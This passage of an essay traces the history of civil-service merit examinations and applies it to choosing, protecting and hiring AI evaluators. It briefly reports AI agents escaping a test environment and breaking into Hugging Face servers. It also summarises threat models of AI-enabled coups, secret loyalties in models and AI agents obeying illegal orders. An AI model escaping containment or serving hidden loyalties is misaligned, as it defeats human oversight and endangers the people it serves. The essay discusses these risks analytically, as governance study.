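China before the examinations was closer to the second row. Rectifiers from leading families graded other men of their own class, and a farmer's son had almost no way to form connections with them. The model therefore predicts that examinations would help men outside the great families, especially once anonymous marking made it harder for patrons to interfere. But classical education was so scarce that the men who benefited came mostly from families with some money and books. Moreira and Pérez cite Benjamin Elman's work as evidence that the examinations promoted mobility, because 40–60% of successful candidates came from outside the elite. Elman also thought that the language of the examinations shut out most of the population. These claims are compatible because many people outside the elite were not poor.

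In Britain, the effect of examinations on the poor probably differed between junior and senior posts. MPs had used small posts to win votes, so patronage reached some way down the social scale, and Charles Trevelyan expected examinations to end this practice. For the higher posts, candidates needed an expensive education to do well, whereas the American Commission had set its papers at the level of an ordinary school. If even the American examinations reduced the share of poor recruits, the British ones probably did little to help poor candidates into the higher posts. This is only an inference, because Brufal's records show how British clerks entered the service but not how rich their parents were.

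The Indian Civil Service is an extreme case because educated Indians had almost no connections to the East India Company's directors, so they lost almost nothing when Parliament abolished the directors' nominations. The examination that replaced nomination favoured English candidates, but it still allowed a few Indians to enter the service.

### Why immigrants gained in American cities

American cities began adopting civil service rules in the 1880s. Many historians have argued that native-born, middle-class reformers used these rules to push immigrants out of public jobs. *The Representational Consequences of Municipal Civil Service Reform* (Kuipers and Sahn, 2022) tested this claim using census records of city employees from 1850 to 1940 and the dates of reform in 408 cities. Compared with the decade before a reform, white immigrants' share of manual jobs was 2.7 percentage points higher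 in the first decade after it and 5.2 points higher in the second. Their share of office jobs did not measurably change.

The model can account for both this result and the seemingly opposite one in Washington. In 1880 immigrants already held more than their share of city jobs in Chicago, Cleveland and New York, where they were numerous enough to decide elections. In smaller cities such as Akron and Quincy, native-born politicians did not need immigrants' votes and gave the jobs to other people, so reform took little away from immigrants there. Kuipers and Sahn found gains for the Irish everywhere except in the fifth of cities with the largest municipal workforces, where little changed.

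The Irish accounted for all the measurable gain among immigrants. Nearly 70% of them could read English, compared with 60% of Germans and 44% of Italians. The gains went mainly to the Irish who could read it, but literacy cannot be the whole explanation, because literate Germans gained nothing. In the South, Black residents benefited most. Local officials in some places had excluded them completely from government jobs, and a few now got these jobs for the first time, even under segregation laws.

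There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Some states required reform only in cities above a certain population, so Kuipers and Sahn also compared cities just above and just below that cutoff. They found no clear effect, though the comparison covered fewer cities and was imprecise. City reforms also usually protected employees from dismissal, and Moreira and Pérez suggest that immigrants' share may have risen partly because immigrants who already had jobs kept them.

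It is also unclear how much the examinations themselves contributed to these gains. The gains came in manual work, for which cities sometimes used other checks. New York asked some applicants for character references from two respectable citizens, and an Ohio law required labourers to prove that they were sober. Many immigrants may have benefited more from politicians losing control of the jobs than from the written test. The census figures record birthplace and race but not family wealth, so they do not show whether the poorest immigrants gained.

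### A photograph with every application

An examination can also do little for a group if officials discriminate against its members after the papers are marked. Under the Pendleton Act, departments still chose among the highest scorers and decided what work to give them. In 1913 President Woodrow Wilson's administration began to segregate Black and white federal employees. A year later the government began to require a photograph with every job application. The merit hiring rules had not formally changed, but the photograph made it easy to reject a Black candidate who had scored well.

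Aneja and Xu (*The Costs of Employment Segregation*, 2020) cite historical evidence that Black candidates had regularly scored as well as white ones on federal examinations. To measure the effect of segregation on pay, they used staff registers from 1907 to 1921 to match Black employees with white employees of the same sex and similar age who worked in the same bureau for similar pay in 1911. After Wilson took office, the pay gap between these groups grew by 3.4 to 6.9 percentage points. The lower figure allows for the possibility that Black employees' pay would have fallen behind with age anyway.

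Almost all the increase came from Black employees ending up in lower-paid jobs. Education and experience also raised their pay less than before, relative to white colleagues. Aneja and Xu found no similar widening when Theodore Roosevelt succeeded William McKinley in 1901, or among comparable workers in private firms during Wilson's presidency. The effect was largest in the Treasury, the Navy and the Post Office, which were among the quickest to segregate. These checks make it likely that the policy was responsible.

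Aneja and Xu could link only about 30% of employees to the census, and their records for the Post Office, the biggest employer, covered only its headquarters. They also had no data on rejected applicants, so they could not measure how many people lost a job because of the photograph. But the pay figures cover people who had already been hired, and Wilson's officials could keep the examination and still take away much of what a Black clerk had gained by passing it.

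### The PACE dispute

From 1974 the US federal government used the Professional and Administrative Career Examination (PACE) to fill entry-level posts in 118 occupations, from computing to outdoor recreation. All applicants took the same test of general reasoning, vocabulary and arithmetic. In 1979 Angel Luevano and other applicants who had failed it sued the government, arguing that PACE discriminated against Black and Hispanic candidates.

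Lawyers for the applicants set out the results of sittings in early 1978 in LDF's *Background Memorandum Regarding the Settlement of the PACE Case* (1981). (LDF, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, was one of the civil rights groups that represented them.)

| Group | Number tested | Scored 70 or more | Scored 90 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45,539 | 42.1% | 8.5% |
| Hispanic | 2,694 | 12.9% | 1.5% |
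| Black | 6,488 | 5.0% | 0.3% |

A candidate needed 70 to pass, but in many areas only those who scored 90 or more had a realistic chance of a job. With extra points for good university grades and military service included, 13.2% of white candidates and 0.6% of Black candidates reached 90. The extra points made little difference to this gap. Unequal access to university could not directly explain it, because more than 90% of candidates had a degree or were about to get one.

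Unequal results alone did not make a test illegal. In 1971 the Supreme Court had ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that if a test disproportionately excludes Black applicants, the employer must show that the test is related to the job. Even if the employer shows this, applicants can win by identifying another method that would serve the employer as well and exclude fewer people. The dispute therefore depended on whether people who scored high on PACE did better work.

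The government thought scores on the Professional and Administrative Career Examination predicted job performance, and called it the most thoroughly researched test in the history of the federal service. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund replied that officials had compared scores with job performance in only four of the 118 occupations the test covered. William Burns, an industrial psychologist who advised the applicants, thought it absurd to use one set of verbal puzzles for so many kinds of work. He expected tests designed for particular jobs to find better employees from every group.

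The two sides settled in January 1981, before any court had decided whether PACE was valid. Their agreement, the Luevano decree, required the government to phase out PACE and look for alternatives that did not disadvantage Black or Hispanic applicants. One warning sign was an appointment rate for either group below 80% of the white rate. In the meantime, agencies could directly hire graduates who had high grades or ranked in the top tenth of their class.

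The government struggled to find a replacement. According to the Justice Department's *Motion to Terminate the Consent Decree* (2025), it developed six new examinations in the first decade. OPM's own studies found that the methods that best predicted performance also produced the largest gaps between groups. Another test, Administrative Careers With America, appeared in 1990, but agencies had largely stopped using it by the mid-1990s. Some then used a version in which applicants rated their own abilities, but most relied on résumés, interviews and questionnaires.

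The motion was one party's case for ending the decree, but this history weakens Burns's argument. If better tests for particular jobs could have removed the gap, six attempts should have made more progress. PACE may still have been the wrong test for some of the 118 occupations, because a test can predict performance fairly well on average and still be a poor guide to who will be good at a particular job.

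Not every test reduces minority hiring. Moreira and Pérez discuss a study by Autor and Scarborough of a retail firm that began testing applicants and hired the same proportion of minority workers as before. They suggest that private firms may already have given education a lot of weight, so a test changed little. The jobs were also less desirable than federal posts, so better-off people had less reason to compete for them.

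In March 2025 the Trump administration asked the court to end the decree, arguing that it was unworkable and discriminated by race. The court never ruled on that argument. The two sides agreed in July that the decree had expired by its own terms, and the judge dismissed the case on 1 August (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Luevano v. Ezell*). Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said in a Justice Department statement (2025) that federal jobs were open again on merit, not race. Luevano told Payton (2025) that the decree had helped millions of people and that 70% of those who used the scheme for graduates with high grades were white (*Luévano Consent Decree determined in 1981 written civil service test unfair*).

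If Luevano's figure is correct, the charge that the scheme served only minorities is wrong. The figure also suggests a limit to what the decree could achieve, because the scheme replaced one measure of academic success with another. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, retired what remained of the 1990 test in February 2026. In *Sunsetting Luevano One Test at a Time* (2026), he argued that without strong tests, agencies had too often hired people for their connections, degrees or opinions of themselves. If agencies did rely more on connections, the poor may not have gained from the end of PACE. However, the published results compare racial groups and don't show how rich or poor candidates of each race fared.

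### Do examinations make privilege look fair?

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had a more basic objection. As Moreira and Pérez summarize his view, Western states introduced civil service examinations mainly to justify the power of people who already had the most education and culture, and the examinations made no real difference to officials' social backgrounds. A child who grows up with books and educated conversation has a head start that the examiner sees only as ability. A minister's nephew who wins a post by examination may therefore seem to deserve it, even to the candidates he beat, whereas everyone could see the favour if his uncle had simply given it to him.

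Some of the evidence supports Bourdieu. The richest fifth of American families kept its share of the jobs filled by examination, and now had test results to justify it. Robert Lowe wanted British officials to share the outlook of the public schools, and testing candidates in Greek was a more respectable way to select for that outlook than asking which school they had attended.

But Bourdieu was wrong about the United States if he meant that examinations did not change who got in. They moved about a tenth of the jobs in question to the second-richest fifth of families. The poor did not gain, but the families who did were not the same elite as before. Bourdieu's account also leaves out party patronage, which had given poor men a larger share of these jobs than examinations did.

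His claim about motives is also too simple. The psychologist Lee Cronbach wrote in 1975 that supporters of testing had wanted to help talented poor people get opportunities that usually went to people with wealth and status. Some surely did, but the Republicans who voted for the Pendleton Act were largely trying to protect their own officeholders. Even if nobody introduced an examination to make privilege look fair, it could still have that effect, so good intentions are only a partial answer.

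Wilson's government provides better evidence that examinations did not simply serve the dominant group. Richer white candidates had many more advantages in preparing, but Black candidates were still passing the anonymous examinations. Officials who wanted to keep them out needed photographs to get around the results.

The rest of Bourdieu's theory is hard to test because it can explain either result. If few poor candidates pass, the examination protects the elite, and if some do, their success protects the elite even better by making the system look fair. Evidence about what people believed would help more than further counts of who passed. Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia's work suggests that visible merit did help people accept the Chinese system, but the resentment of failed candidates in China and Indonesia shows that people who lose do not always believe they deserved to.

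## What do these precedents suggest for control of AI?

Few of the people who control advanced AI won their posts in open competition. Founders and investors choose the directors and executives who decide when an AI company releases a model. The executives choose the staff who train the strongest models and can use them before anyone else. In government, presidents and ministers appoint the officials who can delay or restrict a release, and small public bodies employ the people who test models.

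The US testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, but replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still joining (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. Fall resigned in July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

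More senior officials have the real power over releases. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic, which then took the affected models offline. The White House said Anthropic had given an organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to its Mythos model, but Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also blamed personality clashes. In October Trump gave the White House's AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

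Hardly anyone writing in 2025 or 2026 has applied the history of merit hiring to the posts that control AI. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) deals with equal opportunity, but for people who want to use AI. Any lesson for the posts that control it is therefore an untested extrapolation from the history.

### Who owns the posts?

The emperor, the British government and Congress could open offices to talent because the offices belonged to the state. Gladstone needed only an Order in Council to do it in 1870. Anthropic is a private company, so its board could not be opened this way. In this respect, AI founders are more like the French officeholders who owned their posts than like Chinese ministers. France did not end that system until the Revolution.

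The East India Company is a more useful precedent. Parliament could take away its directors' power to make appointments because the Company governed India under a charter that Parliament had to renew. AI companies need no such charter, though they need government contracts and permission to export. The US government also depends on them. When it banned Anthropic's products from federal agencies, it allowed six months to phase them out and later softened the ban, according to the law and national security publication Lawfare.

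Reuters reported in *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) that Trump has considered having the government buy stakes in AI companies. A large enough stake would let the government choose some directors. But the president's appointees would probably do the choosing, and nothing would require them to choose by competition.

A government can avoid the problem of ownership by hiring its own testers and requiring companies to admit them before a release. Without that requirement, even testers hired through a fair contest can do little, because a company may turn them away. The United States has relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" in September, and that by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

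### Who would want them opened?

Each of the earlier openings had a backer in power who expected to gain from it, and public alarm alone was not enough. Even after Garfield's murder, Congress did not pass the Pendleton Act until Republicans feared losing the presidency. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Incidents like this strengthen the case for better testers, but they don't give anyone in power a reason to give up choosing the testers.

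A president who distrusts the AI companies might want evaluators who owe them nothing, just as an emperor could benefit from officials without great families behind them. But he would probably want those evaluators to answer to him. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The following month, ABC News reported that two former officials said CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute the staff's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money, and both could be right.

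AI companies might support open hiring if respected testers reassured their customers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, but it might not accept testers chosen without industry input.

A party that expects to lose the next presidential election has a better motive. Like the Republicans of 1883, it could require examinations for evaluators so that the next president could not give the jobs to his friends. It would probably also try to protect its own recent appointees, as Cleveland did in the Railway Mail Service. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports, so some of them want to know what the testers find.

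### Testers and decision-makers

Even with a powerful backer, a reform would probably reach junior posts first, as the British and American reforms did. An examination for AI evaluators could therefore leave every decision about releasing AI systems to company executives and political appointees.

Examination graduates took about two centuries to become the majority of China's chief ministers, but AI companies release new models every few months. To affect those releases, the reform has to give evaluators some influence while they are still junior.

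The law could require government AI evaluators to publish a summary of each test and send the full results to a committee of Congress, so that their findings reach people outside their own chain of command. A superior could still ignore a warning, but would find it harder to hide. This might do more good than choosing evaluators better, since even excellent ones have little influence if nobody outside the government reads their reports.

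### Officials who can refuse

All three historical systems supplied people to governments that could not work without them. Officials could delay an order, leak it or refuse to carry it out, however they got their posts, and this was a check on those who gave the orders. AI can now do much of the officials' work, and the loss of this check may matter more than how governments choose the officials who remain.

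Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have served people's interests largely because they needed people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. Even totalitarian states needed people to staff their security forces. States that live on oil income depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI produced most of a country's wealth and ran its administration and police, its rulers would need neither their citizens' money nor their cooperation.

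Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt AI willingly, because rival states will use it and it is cheaper than human staff. A well-controlled AI system also doesn't build its own power base or defy orders out of conviction. These traits would have appealed to the Yongzheng emperor, who valued officials he could easily remove.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster danger. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but a leader whose AI systems were loyal only to him could do without most of these people. The paper also warns that someone could build secret loyalties into a model, or that a few people could gain exclusive use of the most powerful systems.

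Replacing officials with obedient AI agents could make an illegal order much more likely to succeed. Suppose the order needs the cooperation of *n* officials, each of whom independently refuses with probability *p*, and a single refusal stops it. The order then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2% and *n* is 200, it succeeds about 2% of the time. If AI agents that always obey take over 195 of the 200 jobs, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

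Real officials are a weaker check than this, because they copy one another and a ruler can replace the first few who refuse. AI agents might also refuse. But 195 copies of the same model will tend to make the same choice, so the check would depend mostly on how the developers trained the model and whether anyone outside the company verified the result.

American lawyers have begun to make similar arguments about the presidency. According to the Institute for Law & AI, soldiers and civil servants check the president partly because they have their own duty to obey the law. DiNapoli (2026) quotes Rozenshtein's view that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) discusses how AI could remove such limits. Rozenshtein told Jack Goldsmith, another law professor, that he meant the AI of the next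 three to five years, not superintelligence.

These arguments face good objections. Human officials have often carried out terrible orders, and an elected president has a fair claim to their obedience. An article in Lawfare on perfectly obedient AI agents grants that they might make government more efficient and more responsive to voters. Schneier on Security's *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans* (2025) describes the number and continuity of civil servants as ballast against change. That number and continuity can also hold back changes that voters have asked for.

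*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, governments might still need large human staffs. AI systems are also not yet perfectly obedient, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, so a ruler who relied on them would be taking a risk.

It is also hard to say how far AI has already replaced officials. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* cites an official inventory from April 2026 that listed 3,611 uses of AI in the executive branch, about half of them in operation or being tested. The inventory does not show how many officials' jobs AI has taken over, or whether any of those officials could have stopped an illegal order.

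If AI does more of the government's work, ordinary clerks will have less power and the people who train, test and instruct the models will have more. The posts most worth opening would then be those that control the models. Opening thousands of junior posts could look like a major reform but do little to spread power.

### Examinations that AI can pass

A candidate who takes an online test at home can ask an AI model to answer it. The score may then show little more than which model the candidate used. Holding the test in a supervised room solves this problem, at some expense. The US Civil Service Commission held supervised exams in every state in the 1890s, so a national system is practical.

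Supervised tests may still measure the wrong thing, as the eight-legged essay did. If evaluators use AI to write code and reports at work, an essay they write without it is weak evidence of how well they will do the job.

A better test would give every candidate the same AI model and a safety report in which the examiners had planted ten errors. Suppose the model finds six by itself. A candidate who hands in the model's answer scores six, and one who uses the model well and notices what it missed scores nine. The employer needs to know how much the candidate adds, which is three points in the second case. When a new model can find all ten errors by itself, the examiners will need a new test.

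There may eventually be no evaluation tasks left on which people can add anything. The main reason to employ a human evaluator would then be to have someone independent take responsibility for the result, but written examinations have never been good at measuring independence or courage.

Cheap AI tutors might also help candidates who cannot afford private tutors to prepare, and so reduce the advantage of expensive schooling. But *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* warns that unequal access to the best AI services could widen existing disadvantages. A public body could reduce this problem by giving applicants free access to the model they will use in the examination.

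### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Choosing evaluators fairly does not make them independent if a superior can dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

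OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company was not more specific, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

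The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

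The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company has good reasons to protect secrets about its models, and a researcher with honest motives can still break a rule. But a company could also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of a critic, and outsiders cannot tell which happened without seeing what the researchers shared.

The Lloyd-La Follette Act required US federal agencies to give written reasons for a dismissal. If AI companies had to do the same, they would at least have to name the policy and the material in question. An appeal panel that could see confidential documents would offer more protection, provided the company did not choose its members. Neither measure would stop a company from keeping a critic on the payroll and cutting off his access to the strongest models.

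### Hiring fifty evaluators

Suppose a public body needs 50 people to test AI models. The quickest way to find them is to ask AI companies and a few well-known university laboratories for names. Many of the people they suggest will be excellent, but anyone they don't know won't be considered.

Open application would give outsiders a right to be considered. Suppose 3,000 people apply, 600 of whom have worked or studied at a leading laboratory. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A recruiter with 3,000 résumés to read will still be tempted to look for famous employers first.

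Anonymous marking would remove that temptation, and evidence from Song China suggests that it can bring in able people whom favouritism had kept out. Suppose 10% of the laboratory applicants reach the required standard, compared with 1% of the others. That makes 60 people from laboratories and 24 outsiders. If those who pass score equally well in both groups, outsiders will get about 14 of the 50 posts. Anonymity would not help people who have had no chance to practise on an advanced model. Interviews after the exam could also bring favouritism back, just as the photograph requirement brought back racial discrimination under Wilson.

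Independent examiners would make it harder for interested parties to decide what counts as merit. A panel of company staff might reward familiarity with their tools, and a panel from the White House might look for political loyalty. The body could bar examiners from owning shares in AI companies, but many of the people who best understand the strongest models work for those companies. Letting the government choose the panel creates a different conflict of interest. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the only agencies able to check models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which has enormous leverage over the companies. Congress could appoint some of the examiners, though its members have allies in the industry too.

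Paid training would do more for inexperienced people. If the body trained 150 of the outsiders who had fallen short and 60 of them reached the standard, there would be 84 qualified outsiders and still 60 people from laboratories, so outsiders could expect about 29 of the 50 posts. The body would have to choose trainees for aptitude, or experienced people would take those places too. Most of the winners would still be educated outsiders, because six months of training cannot make up for years of poor schooling.

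Training 150 people at $40,000 each would cost $6 million. Employing the 50 evaluators at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is CAISI's entire allocation. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much.

The body would also need to close side routes around the examination. If it could hire another 50 people as consultants or borrow them from AI companies, only half its staff would have passed. American customs districts avoided the examination after 1883 by hiring more people for exempt jobs, and the British did so through Clause VII. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes a recent example, in which a senior White House adviser used a little-known law to hire staff with ties to a nonprofit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic. They may have been qualified, but an open contest would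 have given other people a chance. But a complete ban on side routes could leave the body without a rare specialist when it needed one.

Protected tenure would help evaluators report bad news. Their employer could give them fixed terms and allow dismissal only for a stated cause, with a right to appeal. This would not protect them from budget cuts. They might also still go easy on a company in the hope of a well-paid job there, so they might need a waiting period before joining a company they had tested. Tenure would also make it harder to remove evaluators whose skills had gone out of date.

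The head of the body would be harder to protect in the United States. According to The UnPopulist, the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision has removed most of the legal protection that heads of independent agencies had from dismissal by the president, except at the Federal Reserve. A president who cannot easily fire 50 evaluators could still replace the person who decides what they test and publish.

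### The case for expert judgement

An expert director could hire a good evaluator within a week, while a fair examination takes months to design and may be out of date by the time the results arrive. Patrons can also choose well, as some of the Royal Navy's admirals did.

Knowledgeable officials also need freedom to use their judgement. Pahlka (2024) told the US Senate that agencies might apply AI safeguards to harmless uses, such as reading the handwriting on envelopes. She argued that agencies need people who can tell where caution is justified and have the authority to act accordingly. In ChinaTalk's *America's Civil Service*, Kevin Hawickhorst argues that early twentieth-century US agencies were so capable because they employed experts such as entomologists, engineers and agronomists.

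These are strong arguments for expertise, but weaker ones for leaving appointments entirely to one person. Collin Burns had worked at two leading AI companies, so he was an obvious choice of expert to run the US testing centre. The discretion that let the Commerce Department choose him quickly also let the administration drop him within days. Robertson's study of India suggests that examinations can identify excellent people for difficult work, although the long search for a replacement for PACE shows how hard it can be to design a good exam.

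The Pendleton Act combined the two methods by letting departments choose among the top few scorers. The effect of such a rule depends heavily on its details. In the example with paid training, 144 people reached the standard. If the director could choose any 50 of them, he could take all 50 from the 60 laboratory applicants and appoint no outsiders. If he had to fill each post from the top three names left on the list, he would have to hire 50 of the top 52.

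For urgent work, the body could let the director appoint five more people without an examination. It would publish their names and his reasons, and end their contracts after a year unless they passed the next examination. If he could renew the contracts indefinitely, companies and politicians would soon send him candidates.
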